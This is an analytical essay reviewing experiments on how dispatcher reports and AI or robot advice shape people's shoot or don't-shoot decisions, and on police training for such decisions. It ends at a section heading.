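The drift diffusion model, a standard account of fast choices between two options, uses both the answers and their speed. It represents the decision as a running total of evidence that fluctuates between two boundaries, "don't shoot" at 0 and "shoot" at a height *a*.

The total begins at a starting point, a fraction *b* of the way up. A value of *b* above 0.5 means the person already leans towards shooting. Evidence then arrives in small, noisy amounts at an average rate *v*. A gun pushes the total up (positive *v*) and a phone pushes it down (negative *v*), faster if the object is easy to recognise. The person answers when the total reaches a boundary, so a larger *a* means more caution, with slower answers and fewer errors of both kinds. Unlike *a*, the threshold *c* in signal detection favours one answer over the other. The model also adds a fixed time for seeing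 the picture and moving the finger.

With noise of a standard size, the probability of shooting is

P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2*vab*)) / (1 − e^(−2*va*))

Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Police Officers’ Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, give typical values for the photograph task. With *a* = 1.13, *b* = 0.556 and *v* = −2.33 for a harmless object, people wrongly shoot about 9% of the time. Raising the starting point, *b*, to 0.70 increases that to 20%. Weakening *v* to −1.46 instead, as if the object had become harder to recognise as harmless, has the same effect. Errors are quicker with the raised starting point than with the weaker evidence, because the total starts closer to the level at which people shoot.

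### Reports that are right three times in four

Johnson and colleagues fitted this model to the photograph task after adding a dispatcher. Before each picture, participants read a message for two seconds, such as "The suspect is an armed Black male." The messages always gave the man's race correctly. Half of them mentioned a weapon, and the man was armed in 75% of those trials and 25% of the others. Participants were told only that the weapon information would "generally (but not always) be correct". They had 650 milliseconds to answer.

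In the last of the three studies, 100 officers did the task either with such messages or without any. Those who read messages made these errors. d' and c follow from their average error rates.

| | Weapon reported | No weapon mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed men shot | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| Armed men not shot | 14.5% | 25.0% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.14 | 0.22 |

The dispatcher's report moved the officers' threshold for shooting but left their sensitivity almost unchanged. As the right-hand column shows, officers failed to shoot a quarter of the armed men when the report did not mention a weapon, which resembles an omission error.

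The officers gave the report less weight than it deserved. A mention of a weapon raised the odds of a gun ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1. At their level of sensitivity, the best threshold should have moved by ln 9 / 1.81, or about 1.21, however they weighed the two kinds of error, but theirs moved by only 0.36. If both errors were equally bad, making full use of the report would have meant shooting 38% of the unarmed men it wrongly described as armed, while reducing total errors in trials with a weapon report only from about 16% to 14.5%. An overseer who gives a fairly reliable alert its proper weight can therefore do more harm to the people it wrongly flags than one who gives it too little.

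False reports influenced Taylor's officers more, perhaps because each officer heard only one report and had no warning that it might be wrong. Johnson and colleagues' participants were warned, and they found out after each picture whether they had answered correctly. Repeatedly encountering false reports may have taught them some distrust, which is the purpose of failure exposure. Neither experiment varied the warning or the feedback, though, so this is only a guess.

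### Trying to ignore the report

Johnson and colleagues had expected a weapon report to move the starting point towards "shoot". In both studies that used messages, the starting point moved slightly the other way, among both officers and students. To check the measure, they gave students more points for shooting in one block of trials and for holding fire in another, and the starting point moved as expected.

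Participants gathered evidence for shooting faster after a correct dispatcher report, and evidence that the object was harmless more slowly after a false one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that participants tried to correct for a report they did not fully trust, but then looked for confirmation of it, asking whether the man had a gun when they should have asked what he was holding. Several officers and students said they had tried to ignore the weapon information, but their error rates show that they did not succeed.

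Taylor's officers seem not to have noticed that the dispatch information had influenced them. When he asked them afterwards why they had or hadn't fired, they often mentioned the hand moving out of the pocket. "None of them brought up the dispatch information," he told the *Inlander*, a newspaper in Spokane. If overseers of machines are similar, telling them to disregard a doubtful alert will achieve little, and asking them later whether it swayed them will not reveal much.

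### Race and the immersive simulator

Dispatch information may also change the effect of race. Without any message, students in the last study shot 23.1% of unarmed Black men and 18.3% of unarmed white men. In the model, this difference came from how they gathered evidence. Officers started closer to "shoot" for Black men, but their greater caution and skill kept this from producing a significant difference in whom they shot. Both biases disappeared when a message stated the man's race in advance. Johnson and colleagues caution that participants could have noticed that a man was probably unarmed when the message gave only his race.

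Pleskac and colleagues' later study makes that result look less general. They showed 659 Milwaukee officers up to 32 videos each, averaging about 25 seconds, and the officers fired by pulling the trigger of a handgun. Every scenario began with dispatch information, ranging from a minor traffic offence to the identification of an armed robbery suspect. When suspects were not antagonistic, officers still shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, by a factor of about 1.5 (interval about 1.0 to 2.0), according to Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025). *Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* attributes the difference to how officers gathered evidence once they could see the object. The dispatch messages gave the reason for the call but, as Pleskac and colleagues describe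 them, not the suspect's race. Perhaps dispatch information removes the bias only when it states race, or only in the simpler task.

The scenario accounted for about 19% of the variation in decisions to shoot, the suspect for 12% and the individual officer for 7%. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that scenarios and suspects changed the officers' initial leaning. Support for the conclusion about scenarios is weak, because a version of the model in which scenarios changed the amount of evidence officers required fitted almost equally well (5,478 against 5,473, where lower is better). Each message also came with its own scenario, so the study cannot separate the effect of what officers heard from the effect of what they saw.

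### Reports that lose their doubts

A dispatcher's report resembles a machine alert partly because uncertainty is often lost before the report reaches the officer. Gillooly (2019) describes taking a call as a trainee call-taker in Michigan about a man with a gun in his waistband. Michigan allows people to carry concealed guns, so Gillooly was unsure how to classify the call. A trainer said to hurry up and enter it as "man with gun", and seconds later the dispatcher sent seven police cars.

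In 2014, a caller in Cleveland told 911 that a person with a pistol was "probably a juvenile" and that the pistol was "probably fake". The dispatcher passed on neither remark (Johnson, 2017, *Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force*). An officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. Similarly, at Kenwood High School, patrol officers received a cancelled automated alert as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

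Officers can also keep the dispatch centre's first label after seeing the scene themselves. Council on Criminal Justice (2024) cites a 2021 study by Gillooly in which officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a call about mental health or public assault as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so.

A dispatcher is an imperfect analogy for an AI detector. Dispatchers relay the words of a different stranger each time, and some callers invent a weapon to get a faster response. A detector produces thousands of alerts of the same kind, so its owner could measure how often they are right and tell the overseer. Someone reviewing a camera alert also judges the same image that triggered it, whereas an officer sees the scene firsthand. People may also trust a machine more or less than a dispatcher who gives the same warning, and only experiments with machine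 advisers can settle this.

### What officers could learn

The lesson for officers is to treat the dispatcher's report as a hypothesis and arrive asking what the person is holding and what else could explain the call. Taylor also recommends tactics that give officers more time, such as keeping their distance or staying behind cover. The equivalent for a person overseeing a machine might be a procedure that delays the armed response while someone checks the image.

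Johnson and colleagues also propose changing the dispatcher's report. Dispatchers would ask callers how sure they are, especially about weapons, and pass the answer on. Withholding weapon information altogether would be a poor solution, since true reports helped officers in both experiments. *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes* (Frayne and Clawson, 2023), published in a dispatchers' professional journal, cites the Johnson study in support of routinely telling officers about race and weapons. The study partly supports this, but officers in it also shot more unarmed men when the weapon report was wrong.

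Kim Turner's course *Dispatch Priming* teaches dispatchers how their words can influence officers. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) reports a Chicago trial of training that addresses the broader habit of jumping to conclusions. But neither Taylor nor Johnson and colleagues trained anyone to resist a false report.

A Dutch virtual-reality game comes closest to doing so. In *Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* (Michela, van Peer and colleagues, 2022), nine police trainers played it for ten sessions. A dispatcher described the hostile figures by body type and eye colour. The eye colour was always right but visible only at close range. Body type was visible from far away, but the share of hostile figures that matched the described type fell from 100% to 50% during each session. Players therefore had to stop relying on body type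 and wait until they could see eye colour, and the game scored their "bias resistance".

The players' performance in the game improved, but there was no control group, so the improvement could have come from practice. The main purpose was to teach slow breathing. The figures in the game were zombies in a car park, and the experiment did not test whether players would doubt a false report about a real person.

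## Experiments in which a machine gives the threat assessment

Police officers often acted on a dispatcher's false report of a gun, but they might treat a machine's report differently. People who think computers are objective may find a false alert harder to veto, while people who distrust computers may reject true alerts as well. Experimental results have been mixed. In one pair of experiments, participants changed most of the answers that a robot disagreed with, although the robot was only guessing. Australian cadets made about the same decisions with a machine's labels as without them. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine.

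### A robot that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 students to pick targets for an imaginary drone. In each of 12 rounds, students saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried, with no time limit. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that any enemies they spared would also kill civilians.

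After the students had answered and rated their confidence, a humanoid robot gave its opinion. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, whether or not their answers were correct. The students could then change their answers before choosing whether to fire a missile.

Students reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed, so the disagreement changed their minds, not being asked twice. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy was 53.8%, little better than chance. In a second experiment, conducted online, 423 American adults reversed 67.3% of their answers after a disagreement, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers 65.1% of the time with a plain machine that had cameras and gave its opinion in a text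 box, and 67.9% of the time with an animated humanoid.

Following the robot was a mistake, but the participants had no easy way to know that. Suppose a participant is right with probability p and the robot with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the participant is

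p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

For a student with p = 0.72 and a robot that guesses (q = 0.5), this comes to 72%, so the student should keep the first answer. If the robot were right 80% of the time, it would come to 39%, and the student should switch. In general, the student should switch whenever the robot is more accurate. Participants in the second experiment believed the robot was more accurate than they were. On a five-point scale of ability at the task, they rated the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85.

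Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it had admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time, but 12 rounds are too few to support that inference. A robot that was right 80% of the time would disagree with a typical student in about 37% of rounds, and about one time in four it would disagree in six or more of the 12. Nobody told participants which answers were correct, either. Their main error was to assume that the robot was good at the task, and giving them a single figure for its past accuracy might have corrected this better than warning them to think critically.

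Participants gave some weight to their own evidence. Students who kept their answer after a disagreement had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched, and people in both experiments gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. They were also less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". This is mildly encouraging for an overseer of gun alerts, because accepting a false alert would mean changing their judgment in the direction that people resisted.

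### Cadets and civilians

Participants in a study by Kahn and colleagues also answered before they received advice, but they followed it much less often. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

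After giving a first answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They randomized both this description and whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of their trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

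The paper also reports that both groups showed far more algorithm aversion than automation bias, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because Kahn and colleagues say they looked for advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest that they counted every trial. If 702 people each saw five easier aircraft and got AI advice on four ninths of them, there should be about 1,560 trials in total, which is close to the 1,592 the paper gives. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so someone who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and kept that answer when the AI agreed, would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. The 45% therefore can't show how often people turned down advice that would have corrected a mistake.

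If exactly half the advice was right, the same totals imply that the public switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. Cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times. The counts of right switches are rough estimates that could be off by ten or twenty, but they suggest that cadets were better at telling good advice from bad, as an overseer must be, and were not simply more stubborn.

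### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including courses on AI, may explain why the cadets did better. Selection could also explain it, because West Point chooses its students, and people who would have done well in this experiment anyway may be more likely to get in. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, so the most conscientious could be over-represented too.

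Cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can't read the wing shapes has little reason to stick with a first answer. The statistical adjustment included practice scores, but five aircraft are too few to measure skill precisely. A person who would get 70% right in the long run has about the same chance of scoring five out of five as of scoring two or less. The adjustment could therefore have left much of the difference in skill uncorrected.

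Timing is a further problem, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues accept that greater exposure to AI tools in those three years explains some of the cadets' greater knowledge of AI. They argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task did not change. But people's expectations of AI could have changed. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans (by 26.6 percentage points), while the cadets disagreed (by 6.9 points). Some of that gap might reflect three years of using AI products that make mistakes.

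The analysis found no relation between how much people knew about AI and how much bad advice they followed, once it accounted for which group they belonged to. This suggests that knowledge of AI did not protect the cadets. General courses on AI may therefore matter less than practice at the task, though the experiment was not designed to separate the two. A better test would randomly assign cadets to take such a course before or after the experiment.

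Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the matched public. This suggests good habits among the cadets, although the description didn't help them in the experiment because well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. In practice, it is sensible to consider how well a system has been tested, provided that the testing resembles the conditions in which the overseer will use it.

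### Machine advice and human advice

Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their results show that participants relied too much on advice, but not whether they relied on it more because it came from a machine. Kahn and colleagues tested both kinds of adviser. Cadets switched after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of human ones, and the matched public switched after 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The source and description of the advice made a significant difference only in the full survey of 9,000 adults of all ages and levels of education.

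The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), found a preference for humans. It describes two experiments with a realistic copy of an AI system used in military targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). In the simulated decisions, they assessed intelligence that either an AI or human analysts had provided about a target, as Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler explain in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

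According to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants approved strikes more readily when human officers, rather than an AI, supplied the intelligence, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. This contradicts a common assumption among legal scholars, encouraged by press reports about targeting systems in Gaza, that officers will approve whatever an AI recommends. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

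The paper calls this pattern algorithm aversion, but a gap between two sources does not show that participants rejected the machine more often than its accuracy warranted. They may have had good reason to think human analysts more reliable, or they may have trusted both sources too much, and the human one more. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how often each source was right and how often participants vetoed its right and wrong recommendations.

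The gap could also be larger at high collateral damage even if high stakes don't make people more suspicious of machines. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 85% likely to be genuine if a human analyst identified it and 75% likely if an AI did. Without changing their opinion of the AI, the officer might require 50% when a wrong strike would do limited harm, and approve both targets, but require 80% when it would kill many bystanders, and approve only the analyst's target.

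More detailed information about the target removed the gap between the two sources and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. For vetoes, it matters most whether people became better at rejecting the wrong recommendations. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, showing people more of the AI's reasoning changed how often they followed its advice but did not help them spot its errors. Explanations could similarly make officers as willing to approve a bad target from an AI as one from a human.

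These results give little reason to think that people will follow a machine's false alert more readily than a dispatcher's. They also do not show that people will veto the machine's false alert more often, since the Israeli participants were considering planned strikes and the others were judging pictures.

### Labels on people in plain view

In the Australian experiments, participants could see the possible threat for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested army, navy and air force cadets, who used a mouse to aim a remote gun. The cadets had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each of 12 clips of about 20 seconds, an actor approached or walked past these colleagues and eventually produced a weapon,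 a camera or a phone. Some clips showed correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software. The labels were on screen from the start, so cadets gave no answer before seeing them.

In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear video, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

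Both rounds would probably have revealed a loss of accuracy as large as the one the robot caused. If each kind of label appeared in a third of the clips, the first round had 216 decisions with a correct label and 216 with an incorrect one. If the decisions are treated as independent, that round had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 11 percentage points. The second round, with 108 decisions of each kind, had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points.

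Smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. If wrong labels had misled cadets in an additional 8% of clips, close to the rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice, the first round would have had about a 50% chance of detecting the effect and the second about a 25% chance. In one set of blurred clips, accuracy estimated from the fitted model was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Even this difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what one would expect if wrong labels misled people. The experiments are good evidence against a very large effect when the view is clear, but they can't show that labels have no effect.

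Cadets made enough errors that correct labels could have helped them considerably. In one setting, the harmless object was an unusually shaped camera. When the label was wrong and the actor wore military clothing, cadets correctly held fire an estimated 32% of the time with clear video and 20% with blurred video. Accurate labels did not detectably improve these decisions.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that, in clear clips, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. That can't be correct if cadets usually shot the man with the camera. The percentages fit the other results if they instead mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of shots were. On that reading, and assuming that half the clips showed a weapon, cadets shot about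 98% of armed people and 44% of unarmed ones. This gives a sensitivity (d') of about 2.1 and a threshold (c) of about −0.9. With blurred video, d' was only about 1.3 and c was about −0.8, so cadets leaned toward shooting in both rounds.

Many cadets thought the labels had affected their decisions. When the video was blurred, cadets said in 45.2% of answers that an incorrect label had affected the decision negatively, and in 37.7% that a correct one had affected it positively. Taylor's police officers never mentioned the dispatcher's report, though it had influenced them, so self-reports may either overstate or understate influence.

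Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that cadets disregarded the labels because they were confident in what they could see. Distrust may also explain it, since many cadets commented that after noticing one wrong label they no longer trusted the later ones. This was reasonable, because as many labels were wrong as right. It also resembles failure exposure, but a trainer would want people to reject only the wrong labels, and these cadets seem to have lost trust in all of them.

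### Highlights and live estimates

The US Army has tested displays that mark people in a soldier's field of view. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 soldiers stood guard in virtual reality while a figure in camouflage walked towards them. They had to use its uniform, which in most trials mixed the two sides' patterns, to decide whether it was friend or enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared at a nearby window. In some blocks of trials, a yellow box or a soft glow highlighted the approaching figure, along with about a third of the civilians in the street.

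The highlights had no clear effect on errors. This is weak evidence about vetoes, because a highlight showed the soldier where to look but didn't indicate who was dangerous. Soldiers let the figure come slightly closer before deciding when it was highlighted with a box (25 metres, compared with 27.7 metres without any highlight).

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) added a real threat assessment in a follow-up, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. A bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. The analysis included 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part.

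Here too, the machine's estimates made little difference to errors overall, but they seemed to matter for figures that started far away in an unmixed uniform. Without the estimate, about 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong. With it, 33% to 39% were wrong, depending on the display. "Friendly" answers were wrong 37% to 39% of the time in every condition. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as growing trust in the machine when the target is hard to see. If so, the trust did harm, because soldiers lost some of their usual caution about calling someone an enemy without becoming more accurate. However, these error rates are imprecise, and this was one comparison among many.

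### The effect of the clock

Few of these experiments put people under the time pressure that a police officer faces. Holbrook and colleagues let participants think for as long as they liked after the images disappeared. Several Australian cadets found the clips too slow and felt no urgency. Kahn and colleagues set real time limits, but they do not report how the shorter limit affected reliance on advice separately from the effect of hiding parts of the aircraft.

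The two Army experiments come closest to comparing slow and fast decisions. In the first, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average. To speed up decisions in the second, the researchers displayed a running score and added a 0.5% chance that a trial would end suddenly with an enemy shooting first. The average fell to 3.3 seconds, and errors rose sharply wherever the uniform gave useful information.

| Share of the uniform from one side's pattern | Errors when decisions averaged 15.7 s | Errors when decisions averaged 3.3 s |
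|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.6% | 27% |
| 65% | 12.2% | 30% |
| 51% | 50% | 48% |

Speed is the most plausible main cause of the increase, because soldiers who waited saw the uniform from closer up. It may not account for the whole increase, since the two experiments used different soldiers and the second had a harder window task.

This suggests that time pressure could indirectly increase reliance on a machine. Someone who must answer in three seconds has weaker evidence, and people with weaker evidence tend to defer to advice, as the less confident students did with the robot. By the rule for disagreements, deferring would often be right. A soldier whose own accuracy drops from 93% to 73%, for example, should start to follow an adviser that is right 85% of the time. The soldier would then make fewer errors in total but also veto fewer of the adviser's mistakes.

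Time pressure might also have a direct effect, if people in a hurry stop checking evidence they could still use. None of the experiments above can separate the two effects, because none varied the deadline while keeping the quality of people's own evidence the same and including both right and wrong advice.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments with pictures or video differ in when the advice arrived, how good people's own evidence was and how long they had.

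| Experiment | First answer before advice? | Own evidence | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Yes | Memory of a photograph seen for 650 ms | No limit |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes | Aircraft with features partly hidden | 10 or 7 seconds |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | No | Clear video, then blurred video | Clips of about 20 seconds |
| Gardony and colleagues | No | Uniform that became clearer as the figure approached | 3.3 seconds on average |

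The quality of people's own evidence explains much of the conflict between the findings. Participants relied most on the robot when they had only a faint memory and could not look again. The West Point cadets could compare the easier aircraft with a guide, and the Australian cadets could watch an actor raise a rifle. The Army follow-up fits this pattern, since the machine's estimate seemed to change answers only when the figure was far away. Blurred video should then have made the Australian cadets rely more on the labels. It did not detectably do so, but this sample was the smallest, and the cadets had already seen the labels fail.

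People who can see that a machine is wrong learn about its accuracy as well as the case at hand. In the Australian clips, the object usually came into view, so participants could see when its label was wrong. Holbrook and colleagues' participants never found out whether the robot had been right, so they could keep trusting it through all 12 rounds even if it was guessing. Many real overseers are in a similar position. A reviewer who passes a gun alert to the police or cancels it may never learn whether there was a gun.

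Answering before seeing an AI's advice does not seem to protect people much from over-relying on it. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing a period of deliberation before people receive the advice, or giving it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But their own participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence in it, with no time limit, and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Kahn and colleagues' participants also answered first and rarely switched, so answering first can't by itself explain either result. To measure its effect, an experimenter would have to assign some people to answer first and others to see the advice first, with the same images and adviser.

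It is still useful to get people's own answer first, because advice that arrives early can change what they look for, as the dispatcher's reports apparently did when officers searched for signs of a gun. Once people have answered independently, advice can only make them reconsider, so experiments that ask for an answer first may underestimate how much an alert influences someone who sees it before the image.

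An overseer of a gun detector normally sees the alert first, because without it there would be nothing to review. One possible solution is to mix flagged images with unflagged ones and hide the machine's verdict until the reviewer has answered. The reviewer's opinion would then not depend on the alert, and any disagreement with the machine would be visible. But reviewers would spend time on images that nobody needs to check, while an alert about a real gun might be waiting in the same queue.

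## Trials of training for shoot or don't-shoot decisions

People seem to resist a machine's wrong recommendation best when they have good evidence of their own. Training might help overseers gather evidence quickly, or keep using it when they are frightened. Police forces and armies already try to teach this for decisions about whether to shoot, although none of the trials below included a machine adviser. There is little research considering how common the courses are. AIR's *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025), which covers reforms of American police use of force, reports little data to support any specific policy or programme.

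Trainees may shoot fewer unarmed people only because they have become more cautious, so a trial must also report how often and how quickly they shot armed suspects.

### Pressure training

In police pressure training, officers usually practise shooting at an opponent who shoots back. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, describes an early trial by Oudejans with 17 police officers. In three one-hour sessions, one group faced an opponent who fired soap cartridges, which hurt, and the other group shot at cardboard targets. Before training, both groups shot worse against the opponent than against cardboard. After training, only the group that had practised on cardboard still shot worse against the opponent.

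Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, found the same pattern with 27 officers. Fear reduced everyone's accuracy before the training, but afterwards it reduced only the accuracy of officers who had practised without fear. The training apparently did not work by calming officers. Voigt and Zinner (2023), in *How to Improve Decision Making and Acting Under Stress*, note that in several such studies people still reported stress and extra mental effort after training, but performed better. According to attentional control theory, the extra effort could help them focus on the task.

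Both trials measured shot accuracy, not the decision to shoot, so they cannot show whether pressure training makes people better at not shooting someone who is unarmed. Aim may also be easier to improve because pressure harms it more. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% but only slightly increased the likelihood of decision errors. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues trained officers in the decision itself in a 2015 study, but anxiety still had a robust effect on them afterwards, according to *When failure is not an option* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024).

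Voigt and Zinner's own trial found no benefit from added pressure even for physical skills. They taught 84 German officers and recruits to defend themselves against a knife, in four weekly sessions of four hours. Everyone did the same exercises, but the instructors added an electric-shock knife, watching supervisors, unpredictable attackers and time pressure for 51 of them. These trainees rated their stress during practice at an average of 65 out of 100, against 43 for the others. Instructors who had not taught the course then scored videos of a staged knife attack without knowing which training each person had received.

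| | Score before (1–5) | Score after (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with added stress | 2.47 | 3.65 |
| Practised without added stress | 2.30 | 3.67 |

Voigt and Zinner offer two explanations for the difference from earlier trials. Defence against a knife requires people to choose a response as well as carry it out, while earlier trials had mostly trained one or the other. The final test also used different surroundings and sources of stress from the practice sessions, whereas earlier trials had usually tested people on the same task and under the same threat as in practice. If the second explanation is right, officers who practise against soap cartridges may learn to cope with that threat more than with fear in general.

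A simpler explanation is that many of the trainees were learning something new. Oudejans's officers could already shoot, so they only had to learn to do it under fire. Instruction in knife defence probably helped both groups so much that the added stress made little visible difference. The trial also had little power to detect a difference. Judging from its statistics, only about 50 people had scores from both tests, and the results are compatible with anything from a 0.8-point advantage for the stressed group to a 1.2-point advantage for the other group.

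Only one trial with live opponents gives figures for wrongful shootings. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) tested 24 military personnel before and after training in which they handled weapons under fire from non-lethal ammunition. In the tests they met an armed attacker, an aggressive person who posed no lethal threat and a passive person. Seven shot an unarmed person before the training. Afterwards none did, and all 24 still shot the attacker.

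This result is encouraging because the trainees were still willing to shoot. But an obvious attacker is an easy case, and people can become much more cautious and still shoot one every time. There was also no control group, so the trainees may have learned from the first test that an aggressive person could be unarmed. The published significance test appears to use the wrong four numbers. It gives a probability of less than 0.1% that a result this strong would occur by chance, but a calculation from the seven people who changed gives about 1.6%.

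### Breathing and biofeedback

Some police trainers try to reduce arousal itself. A person's heart normally speeds up on each in-breath and slows on each out-breath. Slow breathing makes this variation larger, which indicates more activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, the system that restrains the stress reaction. In biofeedback training, trainees see a measure of their heart rhythm as they breathe. In one version, they breathe in time with a circle that grows and shrinks five times a minute, and a light turns green when a sensor clipped to the ear detects that their heart rhythm matches their breathing.

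Andersen and colleagues combined this with staged encounters that required decisions about lethal force. In *Reducing Lethal Force Errors by Modulating Police Physiology* (2018), they reported that 57 front-line officers made fewer lethal force errors after the training, and that their arousal was lower and ended sooner. The study had no control group and compared the officers only with their own earlier performance, so familiarity with staged encounters could have produced some of the improvement in both errors and arousal.

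The police service could not spare officers for the original four days, so members of the same research group later ran a controlled trial of a one-day version. *Testing the Efficacy of a 1-Day Police Decision-Making and Autonomic Modulation Intervention* (Di Nota, Arpaia and colleagues, 2021) compared 82 officers who took the training with 105 on a waiting list. The day included an hour about stress, half an hour of biofeedback practice and seven live scenarios, with breathing exercises before and after each scenario. Officers joined the trained group if their shifts allowed them to return within two weeks, so assignment was not properly random.

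| Lethal force errors | Before | Straight after | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained officers | 3.7% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| Waiting list | 4.9% | not tested | 6.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Di Nota and colleagues conclude that one day of training is too short. Their trial can't establish this, because the officers made so few errors to begin with. The first two figures for the trained group correspond to about 15 errors in 410 decisions and 5 in 246. If the training had halved the error rate, a comparison of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level, and the researchers used a stricter one. The test straight after training was also a different one, a long active-shooter scenario.

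The heart-rate measurements raise doubts about whether calmness was the cause in either study. Trained officers' heart rates rose to an average of 139 beats a minute in the active-shooter scenario, compared with about 118 for all officers in the first tests, but their error rate was, if anything, lower. The untrained officers who returned a year later had a smaller rise in heart rate than at first, although they had learned no breathing technique. Arousal can evidently fall without training, so a study without a control group is hard to interpret. In an earlier trial that Di Nota and colleagues review, officers with 12 hours of biofeedback training did marginally better in a scenario than untrained officers, but their heart rates rose more.

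These figures also do not show whether judgement improved. The researchers counted wrongful shootings and failures to shoot together. A change in the decision threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so a lower total is better evidence of improved sensitivity than fewer wrongful shootings alone. But a higher threshold for shooting can also lower the total if officers start out too ready to shoot, or if the scenarios contain more unarmed people than armed ones.

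### Learning where to look

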